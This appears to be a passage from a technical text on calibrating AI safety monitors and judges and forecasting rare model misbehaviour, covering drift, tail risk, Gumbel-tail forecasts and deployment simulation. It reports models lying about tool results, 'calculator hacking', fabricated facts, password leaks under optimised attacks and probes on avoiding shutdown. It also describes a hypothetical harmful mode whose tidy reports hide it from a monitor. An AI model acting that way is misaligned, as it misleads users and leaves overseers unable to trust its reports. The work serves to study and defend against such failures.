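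Khan and Misri tested whether calibration maps still work when the text itself is altered. Their model, Laya, reads a text and chooses among options that the user lists. They fitted histogram maps on clean text from four evaluation sets, then altered the same texts in six ways, including adding typos, truncating them and putting them entirely in capital letters. Capitalisation did the most damage, lowering Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raising its ECE, averaged over groups of questions, from 0.170 to 0.260. The clean-text map reduced this error to 0.169, while a map fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map gave 63% of the new map's improvement. For a fine-tuned version of Laya on capitalised text, the old map reduced the error from 0.202 to 0.160 and a new one reduced it to 0.091, so the old map gave only 38% of the improvement.

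Khan and Misri also tested each of their seven evaluation sets in turn, using temperatures fitted on the other six. The error fell from 0.143 to 0.099 overall, compared with 0.073 when the fitting and test items came from the same sets. It rose on two sets, one with texts in 12 languages and one with urgency ratings. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of the model when the fitting and test items came from the same sets, but only 21 when the whole test set was new. As in their other tests, the items are synthetic, so the figures may not carry over to real traffic. They also cite Santillana's study of a triage model whose ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 as its data drifted.

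In these two experiments, an old map was usually better than none because the new cases had errors similar to the old ones. A model that was overconfident on clean text was also overconfident on capitalised text. The map's correction for the monitor's lowest band, however, is unrelated to the error on mode B.

### A threshold that failed quietly

The third experiment concerns a calibrated threshold on images rather than a calibration map. Munim and colleagues studied open-vocabulary segmenters, which label each pixel of an image with a name from a user-supplied list. For each pixel, the system returns every name whose score reaches a threshold. Conformal risk control uses labelled images to set this threshold so that, on average, the correct name is missing for at most 10% of pixels. The guarantee requires new images to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

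The researchers set the threshold with a list of 150 names, then reused that threshold with a list of 845. They counted only pixels whose true label was among the original 150, so the images and correct answers did not change. For four of the five segmenters, the miss rate rose to between 13.8% and 15.4%, and it was above 10% in all 500 random divisions of the images. The pattern was the same on two other image collections.

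This happened because a name's score depended on which other names were on the list. One family of segmenters, CAT-Seg, keeps only the 256 names with the highest initial scores in each part of an image, so a correct name could drop out when the list grew. Removing this step from one CAT-Seg model reduced its miss rate from 15.9% to 7.7%. Reweighting the images would not have helped, because the relation between a pixel's score and the correctness of its label had changed while the mix of images stayed the same.

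Someone who watched only the outputs would have had little reason to worry. For one CAT-Seg model, the average number of names returned per pixel rose from 1.91 to 2.16, but keeping the miss rate at 10% would have required 3.47. In all 12 combinations of segmenter and image collection that missed the target, the number of names rose by only 14% to 40% of the amount needed. The fifth segmenter, SED, failed in the opposite direction, returning 8.80 names per pixel when 5.28 would have been enough. Detecting either failure requires images labelled with the longer list, and anyone who has those can use them to reset the threshold.

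Munim and colleagues also fixed the problem by scoring each name against a fixed reference list instead of the user's list, so that adding names no longer affected the other names' scores. The original threshold's guarantee then still held for the original 150 names. For the added names, the guarantee holds if the names with labelled pixels are a random sample of all the names a user might request. If the added names are harder, the excess miss rate is at most the difference in average difficulty, but measuring that difference requires labels for the added names.

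A safety monitor could have the same problem if its developer adds categories to its prompt or replaces the model behind it. The transcripts stay the same, but a score of 0.2 may no longer mean what it meant when the developer fitted the map.

### Correcting a judge's positive rate

Many evaluations report only the share of outputs that a judge model flags. That share differs from the true prevalence because the judge misses some cases and raises false alarms on others. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of positive cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of negative cases that it leaves alone. If θ is the true prevalence, the expected share of flagged outputs is

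p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Srivastava's estimate of the share of triggers uses the same formula. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity flags 1.4% of outputs. False alarms account for about 0.5 percentage points of that, and the corrected prevalence is (0.014 − 0.005) / 0.895 ≈ 1.0%.

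Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a set of human labels and compute a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both. In a test on human preferences between chatbots, they used 10% of the labelled comparisons for the correction, and their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. However, none of the seven judges they examined on that task was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat simply averaging the same number of human labels.

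A calibration map assumes that P(Y | judge's verdict) stays fixed, but this probability changes whenever the base rate does. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead assumes that P(judge's verdict | Y) stays fixed. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true accuracy in the test data at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the estimates compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. The correction therefore handles label shift using only the judge's verdicts on unlabelled data from the new population, and it can supply the new base rate π′ for rescaling a calibration map's odds.

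### When a new failure has its own sensitivity

A judge's overall sensitivity is an average over the kinds of failure it meets:

sensitivity = Σₖ (share of failures that are of kind k) × (sensitivity to kind k).

It stays fixed only if the mix of failures stays fixed or the judge is equally good at catching all of them. Suppose that a judge has a specificity of 99.5% and catches 90% of a known failure, which appears in 1% of outputs. A new failure then appears in another 1% of outputs, and the judge catches 10% of it. The true prevalence is 2%. The judge flags

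0.01 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.49%

of outputs. The developer knows only the sensitivity to the known failure and calculates

(0.0149 − 0.005) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) ≈ 1.1%.

With the new failure, the number of failures has doubled, but the corrected estimate has risen only from 1.0% to 1.1%. With 100,000 unlabelled outputs, sampling error in the flagged share would add only about 0.08 points either way, so the interval would be narrow and would exclude the true rate of 2%. The estimate would even fall if the judge flagged the new failure less often than it flags harmless outputs. Using the correct average sensitivity of 50% gives exactly 2%, but calculating that sensitivity requires labelled examples of the new failure and knowing what share of all failures it makes up.

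There is good evidence that judges' error rates vary in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro exam benchmark. Fiedler summarised each judge's accuracy as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for random guessing. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and the other judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics questions, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

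The correction also divides by J, so a low J magnifies every error. When J is 0.09, a 1-percentage-point error in the share of answers the judge accepts becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimate. In one biology comparison, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reused them for both models. The corrected result then ranked the wrong model higher, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing labels between them, which reduces the saving from sharing.

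The correction is fragile when a behaviour is rare, even if no new failure appears. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the estimated share of similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers. Its classifier was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, and the analysis assumes that this specificity of 96.8% holds for all the pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty is tolerable for a common property, but it is too large for measuring a behaviour with a prevalence of 1%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

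The formula can also be undefined. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality gate of their company's food-ordering agent. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Because the gate raised no alarms, its estimated sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula gives 0/0.

This zero partly reflects how the company had built the gate, which did not use the judge's quality ratings and blocked a conversation only if the agent hung or violated a fixed rule. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the gate blocked none of them. But the judge also missed defects itself. It sometimes caught problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, but rarely caught those that required comparing several turns, such as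 an item in the basket that the customer had never ordered. This is one company's system, but the pattern makes it unsafe to rely on a single sensitivity figure, because the judge's overall sensitivity would fall if the agent started making more multi-turn mistakes, even if nobody changed the judge.

### Alarms that need no labels

Developers can also watch for change directly. A *novelty score*, such as the atypicality measure described earlier, rises as an input becomes less like the fitting data. A *drift test* compares the distribution of some quantity, often the monitor's score, between the fitting data and recent use. Neither needs labels, so developers can run both on all transcripts.

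These alarms can detect large, visible changes. A novelty score computed from the raw characters would easily flag text in capital letters, and a drift test would detect a doubling of the monitor's average score. But they can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. If an agent gets its first French-speaking customers, both alarms may go off even though the calibration map works equally well in French.

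A drift test on the monitor's scores can't detect mode B, however large the sample, if mode B transcripts have the same distribution of scores as ordinary work, because the overall distribution doesn't change when mode B appears. Even when the distribution does change, the change can be tiny. Suppose that 90% of ordinary transcripts fall in the lowest band, that mode B transcripts always do, and that mode B grows from almost nothing to 2% of all transcripts. The share in the lowest band rises from 90% to 90.2%. A standard test at the 5% level would need about 180,000 recent transcripts for an 80% chance of detecting this rise, and an ordinary change in the agent's workload could easily move the share by more than that.

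Novelty scores fail in a similar way when the model that computes them scores an unfamiliar case as familiar. *Trust Issues* (2020) reports that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

An alarm is much more likely to detect the change if it uses information that the monitor doesn't. Suppose a novelty detector reads the agent's commands and flags 60% of mode B transcripts and 1% of ordinary ones. When mode B grows to 2% of the lowest band, the share of the band that it flags rises from 1.0% to 2.2%. The same kind of test would need only about 740 transcripts to detect that rise. The alarm still wouldn't show whether the new transcripts were harmful, since the two-worlds argument also applies to unlabelled data. But if reviewers then read 100 of the flagged transcripts, they would find about 55 from mode B, roughly 50 of them harmful. At fitting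 time, when only 0.6% of the flagged transcripts belonged to mode B, the same review would more likely than not have found none from mode B.

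## What does calibration on average say about the tail?

Because the ECE weights each score band by its share of outputs, a very large error in a small band barely changes it. Suppose that the monitor's highest band holds 0.1% of all transcripts, and that the calibration map gives them a 10% probability of harm although 90% are harmful. The error of 0.8 in this band adds only

0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008

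to the ECE, far less than the sampling noise in Khan and Misri's simulations. The effect on the Brier score is smaller still, at 0.001 × 0.8² ≈ 0.0006.

Checking the band separately can reveal this error. A test set of 5,000 transcripts would contain about five from the band, and usually at least four of those would be harmful. If the map's 10% were right, four or more would be harmful in only about one in 2,000 tests. Checking each band doesn't help with mode B, though, because its transcripts share a band with thousands of harmless ones.

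### Forecasts that fail only in the extremes

The tail of a quantity's distribution consists of its rare, extreme values. Weather forecasters care about the tail because the heaviest rain does the most damage. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a forecast to be calibrated in the tail.

Their forecasts concern an amount Y, such as millimetres of rain, instead of a yes-or-no label. Each forecast is a distribution F, where F(y) is the forecast probability that the amount will be at most y. The usual check uses F(Y), the value of F at the observed amount. For a calibrated forecaster, F(Y) is below 0.3 on 30% of days, below 0.8 on 80% of days, and so on.

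To check the tail, one picks a high threshold t and looks at the amounts above it. The forecast is tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the highest possible amount,

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1, and

P(Fₜ(Y − t) ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u between 0 and 1.

Here Fₜ(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) is the forecast distribution of the excess over t, given that the amount exceeds t. The first condition requires amounts above t to occur as often as forecast, and the second requires them to exceed t by as much as forecast.

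A forecast can pass the usual check but fail this one. In an example adapted from the paper, the day's highest temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 30 °C. On a random half of days the forecast is too cool, spreading its probability evenly over 10 to 30 °C. On the other days it is too warm, spreading its probability evenly over 20 to 40 °C. The middle 50% of the forecast runs from 15 to 25 °C on the cool days and from 25 to 35 °C on the warm ones. Either range contains the true temperature half the time, and central ranges of other sizes also contain it as often as they should. But the true probability of a day above 29.9 °C is 1%, while the average forecast probability is 25.5%.

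The problem also occurs in practice, even after a form of post-hoc calibration. Allen and colleagues compared corrections to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecasts and measurements. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, and each correction replaced the 51 values with a smooth distribution whose centre and spread depended on them. Forecasts corrected with a logistic distribution looked reliable overall, but their tails were too light, so they were unreliable for heavy rain. Forecasts corrected with a distribution designed for extremes were reliable overall and far better in the tail, although statistical tests still detected some error at individual thresholds.

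The logistic forecasts were about 1% better on the usual measure of average accuracy, so a forecaster who chose by that measure would have picked the wrong correction for heavy rain. The paper cites a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule (a measure, such as the Brier score, that rewards reporting the true probabilities) can rule out this mistake, because some forecast with the wrong tail always has an expected score as close as one likes to that of the true distribution.

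Tail calibration applies only where the labels record an amount, such as the cost of an incident, because a yes-or-no harm label has no tail in this sense. Checking it also takes a lot of data. The roughly 400 rainfall measurements above 15 mm are enough to test the forecasts at that threshold but not far beyond it. As with ordinary calibration, an uninformative forecast can pass. For example, a forecast that gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day is tail calibrated.

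### Capping the output where the data run out

Forensic scientists handle sparse data in the tail more cautiously. When they compare two voice recordings, for example, they report a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. A calibration map converts a raw comparison score into this ratio. The most extreme ratios come from scores in the tail of the same-speaker group, the different-speaker group, or both. There are few examples there, so a small change in the sample can change the ratio a lot.

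Vergeer and colleagues proposed in 2016 that examiners cap the ratio at limits set by the test data. Morrison and Poh (2018) describe the rule in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*. To set a limit, the examiner adds one imaginary misleading result to the test data, then finds the ratio beyond which the system would lead to worse decisions than one that always returns 1, the value for evidence that favours neither side.

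A simple case shows how the amount of data sets the cap. Suppose that someone accepts a match only when the ratio exceeds T. With even prior odds, this is the right rule for a person who considers a false match T times as bad as a missed one, and the cost of their decisions is proportional to

share of matches missed + T × (share of non-matches accepted).

For T above 1, a system that always returns a ratio of 1 misses every match and has a loss of 1. Suppose the real system made no errors in a test with 1,000 pairs of different speakers. Adding one imaginary false match makes its loss T / 1,001, which is worse than 1 if T exceeds 1,001. The examiner therefore caps the ratio at about 1,000, even if the fitted curve gives a million.

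The same rule would stop a safety monitor from reporting extremely low probabilities of harm. If the labelled data contain 50 harmful transcripts, the lower limit on the ratio can be no lower than about 1/51. With a base rate of 1%, the lowest probability the monitor could report is about 0.02%. This limit is sensible when a curve extrapolates beyond its data. But mode B transcripts already get 0.109%, which is above the limit, so it wouldn't change their probability.

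### Rare queries and rare responses

A harmful response from a chatbot can be rare because few queries lead to it, or because each query leads to it only occasionally. The *elicitation probability* of a query x is the probability that one sampled response to it shows the behaviour:

p(x) = P(response shows the behaviour | query is x).

One chatbot might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 on every query, while another always responds harmfully to 1 query in 10,000 and never to the rest. If a tester samples queries at random and generates one response to each, the labels have the same distribution for both chatbots. Sampling the same query repeatedly can tell them apart. Thirty thousand responses to any one query have a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour in the first chatbot, but will reveal it in the second only if the tester happens to choose one of its few bad queries. *Estimating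 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and notes that most safety evaluations vary the queries but sample only one or a few responses to each.

Small elicitation probabilities add up over many queries. If a chatbot gives one response to each of n queries, the probability of at least one harmful response is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

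If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million probability on every query, no single query looks dangerous, but the probability that it appears at least once is 63% after a million queries and more than 99.99% after ten million.

### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

The elicitation probability is continuous, so it can show that some queries came closer to failure than others even when no response failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict the highest elicitation probability among many future queries from a much smaller evaluation set. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which also made the models they tested. Their procedure, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, has six steps. In these steps, m is the number of evaluation queries, n is the number of future queries, and all logarithms are natural.

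1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query.
2. Convert it to an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest elicitation scores, and estimate the share of all queries above the i-th highest as i / (m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. Set the share to 1/n and solve for the elicitation score: ψ = −(log n + b) / a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b.)
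6. Convert the result back to a probability: p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose an evaluation has 1,000 queries, of which about one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, as the number of queries rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. A straight line in step 4 means it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold rise, to 4.5 for 10,000 queries and 3.4 for 100,000. In the notation above, a is about −8.0 and b about −27.9. For 90,000 queries, the forecast for the highest elicitation probability is about 0.04%, nearly 400 times the highest value in the evaluation.

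The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three shapes. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share of the distribution above a value falls along a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue for this shape by a loose analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, so the case for the method rests mainly on how well it predicts.

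### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test concerned dangerous information about ten chemicals and nine biological topics. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that a model would respond to each query with one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

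The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the elicitation scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the error in orders of magnitude, averaged over future sets of different sizes.

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A larger evaluation set helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the baseline. Most queries lie in the middle of the distribution, so adding more mainly improved the baseline's estimate of the middle. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and the baseline produced them in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

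The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were all below 0.02 only because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny.

The method did relatively better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when fewer than one in m did so in the evaluation. Its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the baseline. For the probability of at least one harmful response across up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude for the method and 2.5 for the baseline.

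Two further tests used more realistic or more varied behaviour. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku generated at least 100 full responses to each of 10,000 queries, and the researchers counted how many contained a key term from the harmful answer. The average error in forecasting the highest probability of such a response among future queries was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When the highest probability was below one half in the evaluation but above one half among the future queries, the forecast was also above one half 75% of the time.

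In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. The method's average error for individual questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. It lost most of this advantage when the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does in open-ended work.

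These results are good evidence that the highest elicitation probabilities often follow a regular pattern when all the queries come from the same source. The researchers drew the evaluation and future queries from the same pool and did not study distribution shift. They tested forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set, since checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to chance, and that the evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves.

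### A separate mode in 1 of 20,000 queries

To see what that last warning can mean, take the invented evaluation with a forecast of 0.04% and add a separate mode. One query in 20,000 uses an unusual phrasing to which the model responds harmfully 90% of the time. The probability that 1,000 evaluation queries include at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000 ≈ 4.9%.

The mode occurs 4.5 times on average in 90,000 future queries, and has a 99% chance of occurring at least once. So in about 94% of cases, it is absent from the evaluation but appears later.

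The forecast for the worst query is then about 0.04%, but the true value is 90%, an error of 3.4 orders of magnitude. The line implies a probability of roughly 0.3% that at least one of the 90,000 responses will be harmful, but the true probability is 98%.

The observed tail need not contain any trace of the new mode. Let w be the mode's share of queries, and let S_A(ψ) and S_B(ψ) be the shares of ordinary and new-mode queries with elicitation scores above ψ. The share of all queries above ψ is

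S(ψ) = (1 − w) × S_A(ψ) + w × S_B(ψ).

The evaluation's ten highest elicitation scores lie where S is between about 1/1,000 and 1/100. The second term is at most w = 1/20,000, so it makes up no more than 5% of the total there, and even a perfectly measured curve would be nearly straight in that range. The curve bends only where ordinary queries above ψ become about as rare as the new mode, and 1,000 queries are too few to reach that point.

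Extreme value theory doesn't rule this out. Its results describe what happens as the sample grows without limit, and for a large enough sample the tail in this example consists entirely of the new mode. The theory doesn't give the sample size at which this happens.

In the 5% of evaluations that do include the mode, the forecast changes to practically 100%. The new-mode query has an elicitation score of 2.25, while the other nine in the top ten lie between −2.9 and −2.6, and the forecast comes from a least-squares line through these points. But by then the tester has already seen a query with an elicitation probability of 90%, so the forecast adds little.

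### Correcting the forecast or retraining the model

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse this failure as part of a general account of the method's errors. In simplified form, they show that

forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is sampling noise that usually pushes the forecast upwards. In a sample of 1,000, step 3 treats the highest score as one that about 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, but the true figure, averaged on the line's logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,800. The fitted line therefore tends to climb too fast, which probably helps explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were underestimates. The curvature term appears when the tail is not quite straight, and can have either sign. The occupancy term is the shortfall when future queries include a rare, high-risk kind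 that the evaluation lacks.

Underestimates also occur with real queries. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. A curved tail could produce the same result, so this doesn't prove that the prompts contained a separate mode.

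They then tested two remedies in a setting they built to contain a separate mode. A language model had to keep a password secret while users tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a future set of 891 usually contained at least one. The first remedy, post-hoc calibration of the forecast, learned a linear correction from 33 passwords and applied it to forecasts for seven new ones. This reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

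The second remedy was to retrain the model so that its highest scores would follow the line. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 (about 8 for the error itself) and made leaks far less likely. The method needs a safeguard because a model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. Without the safeguard, and with the same split between evaluation and future prompts throughout, retraining improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak on new passwords from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

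Other follow-up work improves the estimates of the elicitation probabilities used in the forecast. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator whose results could feed into the Gumbel-tail method. More exact values for the ten highest queries would make the line more accurate for the modes those queries belong to, but would not change the forecast for a mode that no evaluation query belongs to.

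Retraining doesn't remove that limit either. The training sets for the password game contained the optimised attacks, and the researchers tested the retrained model only on new passwords with the same kinds of attack.

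## Which held-out data can reveal a missing behaviour?

A test can reveal a missing behaviour only if the test data contain it. Developers usually test a calibration map on *held-out data*, labelled cases that they keep out of fitting and usually choose at random.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled transcripts from the monitor's lowest band, fits the map on a random half and tests it on the other half. There is a 37% chance that the 10,000 transcripts include none from mode B, and a 37% chance that they include exactly one. If that one is harmful and lands in the held-out half, it raises the number of harmful transcripts there from about 5 to about 6, which is too small a change to notice.

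A random split shows whether the map has fitted noise, as isotonic regression can when there are few labels, but it can't reveal behaviours missing from the whole collection. The two halves also share any labelling mistakes. If reviewers read only the agent's tidy reports, they will mark mode B transcripts as harmless in both halves, and the map will look well calibrated.

### Groups, periods and sources

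Other ways of choosing held-out data make the test differ from the fitting data on purpose.

| Held-out data | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases | The map has fitted noise | Behaviours missing from the whole collection, and shared labelling mistakes |
| Whole groups, such as every transcript that uses one tool | Score and outcome are related differently in that group | Groups unlike any in the collection |
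| A later period | The relation or the mix has changed over time | Changes after the period ends |
| A new source | The map doesn't transfer to that source, or its raters label differently | Sources that nobody has collected |
| Replayed conversations | A new model behaves differently in familiar situations | Situations that no past conversation contains |

When developers hold out a whole group, they treat a known mode as if it were unobserved. The split by secret word did this for the activation oracles and exposed errors that the random split had hidden. A pass is harder to interpret, because the number of groups matters more than the number of cases. If a map passes on all of 20 held-out groups, each with thousands of transcripts, up to 14% of all such groups could still fail, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. That limit holds only if future groups resemble random draws from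 the same population, and a group created by a newly added tool may not.

Holding out a later period matches how people use a calibration map, since they apply it to outputs that came after the fitting data. A random split across the year would put every month in both halves and hide any drift. Evidence from ChatGPT traffic suggests that such drift can be large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) found that the typical misbehaviour's rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, may explain part of this. If a map passes on July's transcripts, it has been tested against changes up to July, but not against a tool that the agent gets in August.

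New sources can add modes the developer has never seen, such as another company's customers or another language. However, scores can also differ between sources for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether real conversations were tests. Differences in which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variance in these judgements, mostly through writing style. A monitor that fails on another model's transcripts may therefore be reacting to style.

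### Replaying past conversations

A model that nobody has used yet has no usage data from a later period to hold out. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI instead have the new model respond to old conversations, a method they call deployment simulation.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
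3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of tracked behaviours.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each behaviour, and use the share of replies that the grader marks as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to a random sample of real conversations and compare.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 behaviours. Eleven are disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or shortcuts, such as inventing a tool's results. A GPT-5 model graded every reply.

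The timing of the forecasts affects how much weight they deserve. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

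The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

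### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5-fold. The paper doesn't state this figure, but its rates for GPT-5.4 are consistent with it, giving a median error of about 1.47-fold over the 20 behaviours. The five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were all too low.

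The simulation also predicted whether each behaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, which is the often-quoted 92%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from 64% to nearly 100%. For changes that large across all the tracked behaviours, the simulation was right 84% of the time. When smaller changes in disallowed content are included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases.

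For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. Those prompts gave the right direction in 7 of the 13 cases and 16 of the 27. Three of the six misses among the 13 were ties on extremism, where no model failed on the challenging prompts.

A simpler baseline, which assumes that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as it was in the last one, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this baseline on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change, so the simulation is most useful for finding candidates that need a closer look. It did beat the challenging prompts on average (p = 0.006),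 but its advantage shrank (p = 0.047) when the researchers, after seeing the outcomes, corrected an error that had weakened that baseline. The forecasts they registered before release did not significantly beat either baseline.

Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay and the live system. Williams and colleagues measured these by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and comparing the result with its actual rates. They estimate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the live system.

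The comparison would not reveal cases that the graders consistently missed, because the same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If a grader missed half the cases of a behaviour, both numbers would halve and the error would stay the same. For behaviours such as deception, the graders also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intent.

### What the replay found, and what it could not contain

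In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated search of GPT-5.1's replayed conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging, because nobody had to think of the behaviour in advance. But the researchers ran this check after they knew about calculator hacking, and it was common enough to be a fairly easy target. Their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was also too low by a factor of 21, a much larger error than reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have given.

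OpenAI says a replay can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The paper doesn't state this figure either. It probably reflects the sample size, since the study drew about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models. In 200,000 replies, a behaviour at this rate would appear once on average, with a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Yet a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce about 500 cases of it in that time.

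Williams and colleagues use a stricter threshold of about 1 in 35,000 for discovering new kinds of behaviour in their search of roughly 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. They assume that the search always finds a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. For a 95% chance of finding them all, each kind must be common enough to occur about 20 times on average in the 700,000 conversations, or 1 in 35,000. By the same standard, 200,000 replayed conversations would be enough only for behaviours more common than 1 in 10,000.

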